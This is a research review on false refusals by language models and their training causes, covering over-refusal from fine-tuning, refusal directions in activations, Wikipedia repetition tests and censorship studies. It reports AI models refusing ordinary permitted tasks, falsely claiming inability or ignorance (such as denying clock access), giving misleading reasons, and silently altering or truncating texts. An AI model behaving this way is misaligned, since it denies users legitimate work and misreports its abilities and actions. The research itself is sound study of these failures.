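Zhu and colleagues also describe a "static conflict", which exists before training starts. The model can represent two questions almost identically even though it gets the first right and the second wrong. The training data then labels the first with an answer and the second with "I don't know". Because the model can't easily tell the questions apart, it may learn to decline both.

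The CRaFT method is designed to remove both conflicts. It drops wrongly answered questions if the brief trial training made the model better at them. From the rest, it keeps the correct answers the model was most certain of, and substitutes "I don't know" only for the wrong answers the model was least certain of. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, with the share of refusals calculated from the other two columns.

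| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| The same, but told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers only | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuned with "I don't know" for questions it had failed | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

Before the extra training, the model got 33.2% of the questions wrong. After CRaFT, it declined 45.6%, so for at least 12.4% of all the questions, it said it didn't know the answer after previously getting it right. For the simpler method, the minimum is 8.2%. By this measure, the model declined more known questions after CRaFT than after the simpler method, even though CRaFT is meant to reduce excess refusals, but it also gave fewer wrong answers.

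CRaFT still comes out ahead on the researchers' own score, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. Their geometric definition simplifies to

THS = C₂ − W₂ · (C₁ / W₁)

where C and W are the shares of right and wrong answers, before training (1) and after it (2). Here C₁/W₁ is about 2, so avoiding one wrong answer is worth giving up two right ones. That may be a sensible trade for medical questions. But the score makes no distinction between a right answer that turned into a mistake and one that turned into a false "I don't know".

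Some of the lost answers were not due to the labels. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone cut the model's score from 66.8% to 55.0%, and just permitting it to decline had a similar effect. The mix of examples probably also mattered, because both refusal methods used four "I don't know" examples for every real answer.

### Better tests before training

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applied R-Tuning, chosen for its broad adoption, to models that look up documents before they answer. Retrieval adds another way for a label to become false, since a document can supply a fact that the network lacks.

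More careful testing seems to help. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke each example reply into single claims and wrote five questions about each. They kept a claim only if the pretrained network could answer at least two of its questions and contradicted the claim on no more than two. Another model then rewrote the reply without the failed claims, or turned it into a refusal if too little was left.

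They trained Qwen 3 4B on the results and asked it for biographies of 500 people. It declined 252 times, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset. The share of its claims that were supported by evidence rose from 36% to 56%, but it made only about half as many supported claims. According to Becker and colleagues, almost all the refusals were about subjects on which the ordinarily fine-tuned model had made things up, so most were probably honest. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the model also declined some well-known ones.

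The order of training also matters when a developer wants a model to learn both safety refusals and "I don't know" answers. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned safety refusals first became much worse at answering factual questions correctly, while models trained in the opposite order kept most of that ability.

### Which of these refusals were false

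The experiments differ in what the models ended up saying, and in how well the researchers could show that it was false.

| Source | What the change in training produced | Was the statement false? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | More refusals of harmless requests | Not measured, but the balloon reply gives a false reason |
| Kang and colleagues, random labels | "I don't know" to familiar questions | Yes, about the model's knowledge, if the network kept it |
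| Zhang and colleagues, stock sentences | "It is not known" for recorded facts | Yes, about why the model declined |
| Zhu and colleagues | "I don't know" to questions the model used to get right | Probably, about the model's knowledge |

Fine-tuning can damage a network's stored knowledge, so the condition "if the network kept it" matters. In the CRaFT experiments, ordinary fine-tuning made Llama 3 worse at trivia without teaching it to decline, so some of the later "I don't know" replies may have been true by the time the model gave them. This doubt applies less to the random-label experiment, because that model still answered many familiar questions correctly.

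A follow-up question can test whether a model that refused knew the answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) first lets models decline questions, then instructs them to answer the ones they declined. Most models rarely refuse in the second pass. If a model says "I don't know" and then answers correctly, its claim of ignorance was probably false. Open questions suit this test better than multiple choice, because guessing among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time.

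## Measurements inside models: whether "I don't know" and "I won't" share a mechanism

When a model declines to recite a song, readers can't tell from the reply alone whether it didn't know the lyrics or was following a rule. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes before it starts to reply. Son, Kim and colleagues found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that the two kinds of refusal look much alike partway through the network and separate sharply near its end. This makes it plausible that a model could decline for one reason and state another, but they didn't test whether the stated reasons were false. Other researchers found far less overlap between the two kinds of refusal.

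### Activations and directions

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called *activations* (4,096 per token in Llama-3-8B). A *direction* is a pattern of change across those numbers. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations for prompts that a model refuses, then subtract the average for similar prompts that it answers. Fein and colleagues found a direction for hedging in much the same way.

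The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If refused questions averaged (5, 2) and answered ones averaged (1, 2), the refusal direction would be the difference, (4, 0). Its cosine with a second direction, (3, 3), would be about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied this method to harmful requests. Adding the resulting direction to a chat model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. According to Son and colleagues, most later work also covered only safety refusals.

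### Four matched prompts

If the knowledge questions were about history and the safety questions about weapons, the two directions would differ partly because of the topics. Son and colleagues therefore wrote sets of four prompts with nearly the same wording. In their example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number.

| Prompt | Whose number? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-based refusal | A made-up character in a novel |
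| Its answerable control | The Library of Congress |
| Safety-based refusal | A named woman who lives in the user's building |
| Its answerable control | The building's management office |

For each layer and each kind of refusal, they calculated

d = average over all sets of [h(refused prompt) − h(its control)]

where h is the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. They then took the cosine between the knowledge direction and the safety direction. They did this for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and for a copy of each that they had retrained, first on knowledge refusals with CRaFT and then on safety refusals.

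After several rounds of checks, the researchers had 269 sets of prompts. They kept the 213 in which all six models refused both prompts they were meant to refuse and answered both controls. This gives a clean comparison, but it removes the borderline requests on which a model seems most likely to misjudge or misstate its reasons for refusing.

The filter also accepted any refusal, whatever reason the model gave. A model that answered the question about the neighbour with "I don't have access to phone numbers" would have passed, and its activations would have counted towards the safety direction. The knowledge prompts were about fictional or unverifiable things, so "I don't know" was generally a true reply, and the experiment didn't examine false claims of ignorance.

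### How much the two refusals share

The table gives the cosine between the two directions at the layer where it was highest. The last two columns show how accurately a *probe* trained on one kind of refusal classified prompts for the other. A probe is a simple classifier, which here predicted from the activations whether a prompt was one to refuse or a control. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

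| Model | Highest cosine | Safety probe on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | 85% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B, retrained | 0.75 | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 81% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.75 | 85% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 86% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B, retrained | 0.70 | 86% | 60% |

The directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network. The overlap existed before Son and colleagues retrained the models, and retraining reduced it slightly. So their experiment can't show which earlier stage of training produced the overlap, or whether pretraining alone would have been enough.

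They also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two. This is higher than the cosine but adds no information, because a cosine of c always gives a component of √((1 + c)/2). Even two unrelated directions would have a component of 0.71.

Part of the overlap may come from how the researchers made the controls. In the phone-number example, both controls replace an individual with an institution. The researchers recommended public institutions for both kinds of control in their instructions to the model that wrote them. Subtracting the controls would then leave a difference between individuals and institutions in both directions, which would raise the cosine for reasons unrelated to refusal. Son and colleagues checked that shared wording couldn't explain the similarity between the refused prompts, but they compared whole activations, not the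 changes from control to refusal.

Son and colleagues infer from the lopsided probe results that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later judgement about whether the question has an answer. Simpler explanations are possible. The knowledge probe was about 95% accurate on its own kind of prompt, but it may have learned to recognise invented names, which the safety prompts don't contain. The safety prompts also include some questions the model couldn't answer, such as the one asking for the neighbour's phone number, which it presumably doesn't know. A probe trained on these prompts could therefore pick up signs of ignorance as well as danger.

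The lopsidedness also appeared in two newer models (Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B), in copies retrained in the opposite order, and in 125 matched examples based on XSTest.

### Commit first, specify later

Son and colleagues looked for where in the network the two kinds of refusal diverge. They took the component of the final-layer knowledge direction that the safety direction doesn't share, and measured how far each kind of refusal moved along it at every layer. Both stayed near zero through most of the network, then moved in opposite directions in the last few layers.

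They also estimated which words the final-layer directions make more likely. In the retrained Llama, the shared direction made "sorry" and "regret" more likely relative to "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words on the knowledge side, such as "based" and "presently", from words on the safety side, such as "illegal" and "privacy".

Son and colleagues call their explanation *commit-then-specify*. A component common to both kinds of refusal first commits the model to refusing, and later layers specify whether the reason is ignorance or a rule. On this account, a model asked for lyrics would move towards refusing before moving towards "I don't know that song" or "I won't share those lyrics".

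The late split may be less sudden than it looks, because activations usually grow in later layers and the researchers didn't adjust this measurement for activation size. But they found a similar late pattern when they took the reference direction from earlier layers.

The model must also detect something about the request before it can refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of a user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the formatting tokens that follow clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings didn't always match. If a refusal's trigger and wording are separate in this way, training could change the wording without changing the trigger. This might happen when a developer pairs harmful requests with "I'm unable to help" in the training data.

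### Changing the stated reason from inside

To test whether their directions affect behaviour, Son and colleagues added them to the activations for the answerable control prompts. Refusals rose strongly in the retrained Llama, moderately in Qwen and slightly in Gemma. In a printed example, the reply contained more about uncertainty when they added the part specific to knowledge refusals, and more about safety when they added the part specific to safety refusals. The example covers one matched pair, and they didn't count how often the stated reason changed.

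*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculates directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, of incomplete requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, but the wording of the refusals depended on which direction the researchers added.

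For each direction, they took 25 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and had another model classify the reason in each new reply. With the direction for crime, 88% of Gemma's refusals cited safety or ethics. With the direction for tasks beyond its abilities, all of its refusals cited its own limitations. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. This is true but irrelevant, because the user had asked for instructions, which a text model can write.

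The direction for incomplete requests made Gemma claim not to understand in 76% of its refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues found the same excuse in Anthropic's early preference data.

These are the clearest results showing that a refusal's wording can fail to reflect its cause, but the researchers induced the mismatch themselves. At the strength they used in their main tests, Gemma also refused at least 93% of harmless prompts, so it wasn't behaving normally. The effect also varied between models. With the direction for tasks beyond a model's abilities, Qwen cited its limitations in 84% of refusals, while Llama most often said the request was unclear.

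### Studies that found little overlap

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, asked almost the same question as Son and colleagues and reached the opposite conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the safety direction and the "I don't know" direction averaged 0.05 and did not exceed 0.18 at any layer. Intervening on the safety direction strongly affected safety refusals but did not clearly change how often the model admitted ignorance.

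Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions with no valid answer, such as dividing by zero. Activations in 11 models distinguished these questions from answerable ones, yet the models often answered the impossible ones anyway. The activation direction for recognising an impossible question barely overlapped with the safety direction.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared questions about real things with questions about invented ones, such as who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. The abstention direction had a small overlap with the direction for safety refusals, though well above the 0.02 or so expected between random directions.

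| Source | Questions the model can't answer | Models | Cosine with the safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Fictional or unverifiable targets | Six, from three families | 0.70 to 0.79, at the best layer |
| Itai and colleagues | Invented people, works and places | Qwen3-4B | 0.19, at the most effective layers |
| Du and Hu | Impossible maths and code | 11 models | 0.09 on average |
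| Aaliyan | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 on average |

The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. Aaliyan also tested Gemma-2-9B and got 0.12 at the layer most important for safety refusals, while Son and colleagues got 0.71 for the same model at their best layer. The choice of layer can't explain all of it either, since Aaliyan's highest figure for Llama at any layer was 0.18.

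The prompts are a likelier cause. Only Son and colleagues matched the knowledge and safety prompts to each other in topic and format. Matching removes irrelevant differences, but it can also add irrelevant similarities, and their effect can be large. Du and Hu found an average cosine of 0.24 before they removed what answerable prompts have in common, such as topic and sentence structure, and those common features accounted for about four-fifths of it. It would be useful to rerun Son and colleagues' experiment with controls that replace different kinds of things, for example one person with another.

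Two kinds of refusal can be linked even when the cosine similarity between their directions is low. Itai and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-4B along either the knowledge or the safety direction also changed how often the model declined the other kind of request, while random directions had no such effect. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem likely to share some component, but the figures of 0.70 to 0.79 may overstate its size.

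### From shared mechanisms to false claims

Two other experiments bear more directly on false claims of ignorance and inability. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active for names the model doesn't recognise. When the researchers artificially increased its activation, the model declined nearly all questions about people and things, including one about a well-known basketball player. The feature was already present in the pretrained model, so chat training may have taught the model to use it to decline questions. A model that mistakes a familiar name for an unfamiliar one could then deny knowledge it has.

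Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three vision models the same pictures and questions twice, the second time with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. On one set of everyday photographs, the instruction raised the share of questions declined from 0% to 32% for Qwen3-VL and from 7% to 44% for Phi-3-Vision. Typical replies included "Not visible", which was a false claim of inability for the many pictures showing objects that the model had identified correctly without the instruction.

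The instruction caused the change there, since the models' training stayed the same. Gupta and Chakraborty also showed that blurring or otherwise corrupting the image changed the score of the first word of a refusal, so the image still influenced the reply. This is weaker evidence that the model had seen the answer, because an image can affect whether a model declines even if the model hasn't recognised the object in question.

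To test commit-then-specify on misleading refusals, researchers could collect songs that a model recites under one prompt but claims not to know under another. They could then check whether the model's activations before the false claim look more like those for an unknown song or those for a forbidden one. Son and colleagues' probe results suggest that this would be difficult. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe separating refusals from controls scored about 0.45 higher than one trained on shuffled labels, but a probe separating the two kinds of refusal scored only about 0.11 higher.

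## What released models say when they decline

Outsiders can't examine the activations of most commercial models, so they must judge them by their replies. When a request is harmful, recent models usually give an ethical reason for refusing and almost never claim they can't do the task. False reasons are easier to find in tasks where a researcher can check the facts, such as repeating a long text or telling the time.

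### Reasons for refusing harmful requests

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 12 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies. They tested four of the models twice, once with written reasoning before the answer and once without, which gave 16 sets of replies. The models declined 2,461 times. In 70% of these refusals the model gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, and in 23% it gave no reason. It cited its own rules in 6% and claimed to be unable to comply in about 1% (19 replies).

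The table shows nine of the models without written reasoning. All figures are shares of each model's refusals.

| Model | No reason | Ethics | Own rules | Inability | Apologised | Mentioned its role or being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 73% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 87% | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 89% | 6% | 4% | 40% | 8% |
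| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 92% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 75% | 21% | 0% | 4% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 21% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 18% | 12% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 75% | 6% | 1% | 61% | 10% |

The three models that mostly gave bare refusals, GPT-4o and the two Llamas, are the oldest in the table. The change at OpenAI is consistent with the company's move from prescribing short refusals to rewarding explanations. But Li and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in much more than their refusal training.

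OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have nearly stopped apologising when they refuse. Their models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0% to 4%. Among other developers' models, Llama 3.1 never apologised, even in 2024, while Qwen3-32B still apologised in most of its refusals in 2026.

Letting a model reason before answering didn't reliably make it explain its refusals. With reasoning, the share of bare refusals fell from 18% to 9% for Qwen3-32B but rose from 9% to 15% for GPT-5.3.

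It is hard to check whether a model refused for the ethical reason it gives. Suppose a model declines to help with a weapon and says that weapons hurt people. The reason is true, but the reply can't show whether the model refused because of it or reacted to a word in the request, as the model that wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon probably did.

### Why so few claimed an inability

A harmful request gives the model an obvious reason to refuse, so it rarely needs to cite another. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often models make false claims about their tools or knowledge in everyday use.

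The count of 19 claims of inability is also imprecise. In a sample of 77 refusals, GPT-5.5 chose the same reason as human labellers for 72. If it made mistakes at that rate throughout, it mislabelled about 160 of the 2,461 refusals, so the true number of claims of inability could be several times higher than 19 or close to zero.

The classification rules lower the count too. Li and colleagues told the judge to ignore phrases such as "As an AI language model" when looking for a reason, so "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" counts as a bare refusal. This rule is sensible because the phrase doesn't explain anything by itself, but a user may well take it as an explanation. If a reply gave several reasons, the judge recorded only the one nearest the refusal, so a later claim of inability could go uncounted.

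The old boilerplate has not disappeared everywhere. In a separate count of references to the model's role or nature, Gemini 2.5 Pro made one in 68% of its refusals. The category is broad, though, and includes phrases like "My role is to provide factual, objective information" as well as "As an AI".

One example given to the judge seems to contain a false claim of inability. A user asked for code for a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a legitimate one. Zephyr, the small model that had learned ChatGPT's disclaimers from UltraChat, replied that as an AI language model it was "not capable of writing code". It then outlined the steps an attacker would take.

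Zephyr's claim that it couldn't write code was almost certainly false, since even small chat models can write simple programs. The claim also protected nobody, because Zephyr went on to help with the part of the request that needed no code. A user who believed it would also stop asking Zephyr for harmless code.

### "Too long to repeat"

A better test uses a task that models have few good reasons to refuse. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles. They put "repeat after me:" in front of each of 3,121 pages on 421 social and political topics, and sent them to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model about every two weeks in the summer of 2025, using the same version of each page every time.

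GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 in 5.2%. That is about 27 of every 1,000 requests for GPT-4.1 and fewer than one for GPT-5.

In one refusal, GPT-4.1 said that repeating the article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" was "not practical due to the extraordinary length and complexity". The article was longer than 97% of the others, but GPT-4.1 repeated longer ones on more than 380 occasions. It must have repeated many of these on several dates, since fewer than 100 articles in the collection can have been longer. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation limited only how fast they could send requests, not the length of the texts, and they stayed within that limit.

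From mid-August, when a model refused a page as too long, the researchers cut the page to its first 19,000 characters, roughly the median length, and tried again. Some of these retries succeeded, so length probably contributed to the original refusals. In others, the model still said the text was too long. That explanation isn't believable, because about half of the full articles were longer than 19,000 characters and GPT-4.1 openly refused very few of them.

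The subject of the article may have mattered more than its length in some cases. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, although the pages hadn't become any longer. With only about ten pages per topic, that is a change of roughly four pages, and the researchers don't report the reasons the model gave for refusing them. GPT-4.1 also refused pages about American politicians more often than pages in any other category, but that may be because those pages are long.

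In a separate check, Dai and colleagues sent individual pages to GPT-4.1 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had always accepted that page in the regular rounds. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do with a page. When the outcome changes between attempts, a reason such as length can't be the whole explanation, because the length stays the same.

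"Not practical" implies that a shorter text would work, which was untrue for some texts, though the phrase doesn't strictly deny an ability. A user who wanted the article on the Uyghurs would waste time shortening it and might never suspect that its subject was the problem.

### Other doubtful reasons

GPT-5 rarely gave length as its reason for declining, but the other reasons it gave were fairly weak. It declined to repeat the article "Tech bro", saying the article contained recent claims about real people that it couldn't verify. The user had asked only for the text, not whether it was true. GPT-5 also repeated many other pages about public figures and events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. It refused to repeat "Weinstein effect", an article that lists people accused of sexual misconduct, saying the allegations "could be defamatory". Dai and colleagues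 doubt that an encyclopedia article creates much legal risk, though they didn't analyse the law.

Some replies cited copyright, but Wikipedia's licences let anyone copy its text with attribution, so copyright was at best an overcautious reason. The model may still have declined because it had learned to avoid reproducing long passages of any text. In that case, the reply would be right about the cause of the refusal but wrong about the law.

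Some of the explanations were credible. GPT-5 declined to repeat the article "Ethnic stereotype", saying it contained derogatory stereotypes, as an article on that subject does. It then offered a neutral summary. The refusal is debatable, but the user learned what the objection was.

Models also sometimes failed to repeat a text and didn't say so. Given a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek produced a different one that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". OpenAI's models sometimes agreed to repeat the whole article and then stopped partway, or gave a summary instead. Dai and colleagues call such strategies deceptive, but their refusal rates count only open refusals. GPT-5 openly refused only 1.2% of the texts, but it may not have repeated all the others in full.

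They also warn against taking a model's stated reasons for refusing as an account of how it decided. They regard these reasons as language the models learned in training to use when refusing. Their evidence shows that the reasons fit the facts poorly, but it doesn't identify which training examples or ratings produced them.

### How well refusals track ignorance

Claims of ignorance need another kind of check, because the researcher has to find out whether the model could have answered correctly. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* makes models answer the questions they declined and uses the results to calculate a score called the Refusal Index. The score is 1 if a model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

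Each question has some probability that the model declines it and some probability that the model would get it wrong. The index is the correlation between the two rankings of the questions, one by each probability. A single test shows only whether the model declined and whether its answer was right, so the researchers count the four possible combinations and find the correlation ρ between two bell curves that best explains the counts. They then calculate

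Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

They tested 16 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that even leading models often got wrong at the time. The table gives five of the results. The last column is an estimate calculated from the other figures, and it depends on the bell-curve assumption.

| Model | Declined | Right when it answered | Refusal Index | Would get right among those it declined (estimate) |
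|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 37% | 0.52 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 | 10% |

No model came close to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite declined questions almost at random, since it would have done nearly as well on those as on the ones it answered. Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at declining questions it would have got wrong, but it declined so many overall that those it could have got right made up about 17% of the test. It answered only 9% of the test correctly.

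A model with a good index can still often understate its knowledge. The index measures how well a model ranks questions by difficulty, but how many questions it declines despite knowing the answer also depends on how cautious it is. Telling a model to be more cautious raised its refusal rate but usually left the index about the same.

The developer mattered more than the model's size. Claude models and most Qwen models scored better than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored worse. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* attributes this to differences in training data and methods. This is reasonable because models from one developer usually share much of their training, but the researchers had no access to that training and couldn't vary it.

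The instructions invited models to return the word "UNANSWERED" when unsure, and some versions included example questions with that reply. The refusal rates therefore show how models follow such instructions, but not how they word the "I don't know" that users normally see.

A right answer in the second round also doesn't prove that the earlier refusal was false. If a model gives the correct name in one of five attempts and a different wrong name in each of the others, "I don't know" is an accurate answer. The 20% for Claude Sonnet 4 may include many such lucky guesses. Asking each declined question several times would separate lucky guesses from answers the model can give reliably.

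### Suppression that developers intended

Some models give false answers because their developers trained them to suppress the true ones. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested Chinese open models on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, the Dalai Lama and the religious movement Falun Gong. They asked each model 90 questions on 12 such topics, repeating each question ten times, and used another model to compare the replies with a list of more than 1,500 facts.

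| Model | Replies with at least one false statement | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 43.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.8% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 3.9% | 0.0% |

All four Chinese models made false statements at least twice as often as they refused. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B usually replied that the Chinese government had always protected them, but it occasionally described the reported restrictions on Uyghur culture. Across ten replies to each question, it stated 68.8% of the listed facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. It contradicted another 22.2% of the facts more often than it stated them, and rarely or never mentioned the remaining 9%.

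These variations suggest that Qwen3-32B has much of the knowledge that its false answers deny. When the researchers showed it its own replies as if another model had written them, it also flagged 81% of the untruthful ones as false, but only 8% of the truthful ones.

The percentages don't describe these models' answers about China in general, because Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 questions and kept those on which Qwen3-32B had been least accurate. Their scoring ranked a refusal above a false answer, so the selection favoured questions that produced falsehoods over questions the model always refused. GPT-4.1 mini also had an advantage, because its own replies had supplied the list of facts, which another model then verified.

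The false answers aren't strictly misleading refusals, because the model never declines, but they can be worse for the user. A user who reads that the government has always protected Uyghur traditions may think the question is settled, but would know to look elsewhere after reading "I can't discuss that."

Politically censored answers differ in purpose from a false "I don't have access to lyrics". Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", as Dai and colleagues note, and an answer that hides the Tiananmen killings serves that aim. A developer gains nothing when a model wrongly denies that it can read a file. Testing the model's abilities better before training might prevent the accidental denial, but it wouldn't change an answer the developer wants.

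Casademunt and colleagues did not have the training data, but they state that developers trained the models to censor these subjects. Their evidence is that the models know the facts and that their false statements follow the official line. This is strong evidence of deliberate suppression overall, but weaker evidence that any single false sentence was deliberate, since a model might have picked it up from Chinese news sites during pretraining.

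A model trained on another model's outputs evidently doesn't have to copy all of that model's evasions, particularly if the training text contains few questions on the subject. The researchers considered testing a version of Meta's Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but left it out because it made false statements much less often than DeepSeek-R1 did. They suggest this may be because the underlying Llama network was uncensored.

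### A model that said it had no clock

Two reports describe false claims of inability in ordinary conversations with no harmful requests. In one, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, told the same user six times between 1 and 10 January 2026 that it couldn't find out the time. It had a working Linux command line throughout, as its instructions stated, and could have typed "date" to see the time.

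A model told a user, "I don't actually have real-time clock access." When the user objected, the model checked and said it had been wrong. Minutes later, it made the same claim in a new conversation. The user then saved a standing instruction telling the model to check its tools before saying it couldn't do something.

The instruction didn't solve the problem. On 3 January, the model searched the web for the time, found nothing useful and again said that it had no clock. On 10 January, while helping to revise a paper about this mistake, it denied having a clock and got the date wrong in the same reply. In at least four of the six cases, it found the time as soon as the user objected or told it to run the command.

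The model could do what it said it couldn't, so its words can't mean "I'm not allowed to". A natural explanation is that it was repeating an outdated self-description, since the same words were true of earlier chat models without tools. The quick corrections also suggest a habit of wording, because the model was clearly able to use the command.

But six conversations can't show where the habit came from. Anthropic hasn't published the training examples, and nobody compared this model with a copy trained without such sentences. Other explanations also fit. The model's instructions gave it the date but not the time, so it may have inferred that the time wasn't available. Its training may also have discouraged it from using tools for small questions. In that case training would still be the cause, but the model wouldn't be copying refusals it was trained on.

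The model's explanation was a "cached pattern" that is true of language models in many contexts. This is weak evidence, because a model can't inspect its own training data and the explanation came after the user had pointed out the error.

The conversations don't show how common the mistake was either, because the record contains the six failures but not the number of times the model answered the same question correctly. All six came from one account, whose saved instruction mentioned the problem, and this could have made the model more likely to talk about its limits. Asking for the time in several hundred new conversations, half with the command line and half without, would show how much the model's answer depended on the tool.

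### "This functionality is not available"

The other report, Lee's (2025) *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, covers a single conversation of 86 turns. In it, the model readily assessed outside companies, institutions and even fictional organisations. When the user asked it to assess its own provider or that provider's policies, it repeatedly replied that "this functionality is not available", or that it couldn't judge without internal documents.

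The comparison makes both excuses doubtful. The model presumably had no internal documents from the other companies either, but it assessed them anyway. Discussing one company doesn't require a different function from discussing another. The replies resemble OpenAI's example of a bad answer, in which an assistant says it cannot criticise the company that created it.

Lee calls the pattern "learned incapacity", after "learned helplessness", the psychological term for giving up on solvable problems after repeatedly having no control. The idea is that training gave low rewards to answers on sensitive subjects until the model treated them as things it couldn't do. That matches how reward training works in theory, and if raters or rules had penalised one subject, one would expect a habit limited to that subject.

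Lee also puts the idea into a formula:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A − C)))

A is the pressure on the model to follow its policies, C is its competence at the task, and β sets how sharply refusals rise as A exceeds C. The formula describes the pattern but doesn't test it, because Lee infers both A and C from the conversation instead of measuring them independently. Any refusal can therefore count as a sign that the pressure was high.

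A developer's hidden instruction not to discuss the company could produce the same replies without any special training. The conversation itself could also produce them, because it was very long and a model that has refused a question once tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Repeating the questions in separate conversations, with a model whose full instructions are known, would rule out both explanations. Lee makes no causal claim and leaves it to later work to test whether other users and models show the pattern.
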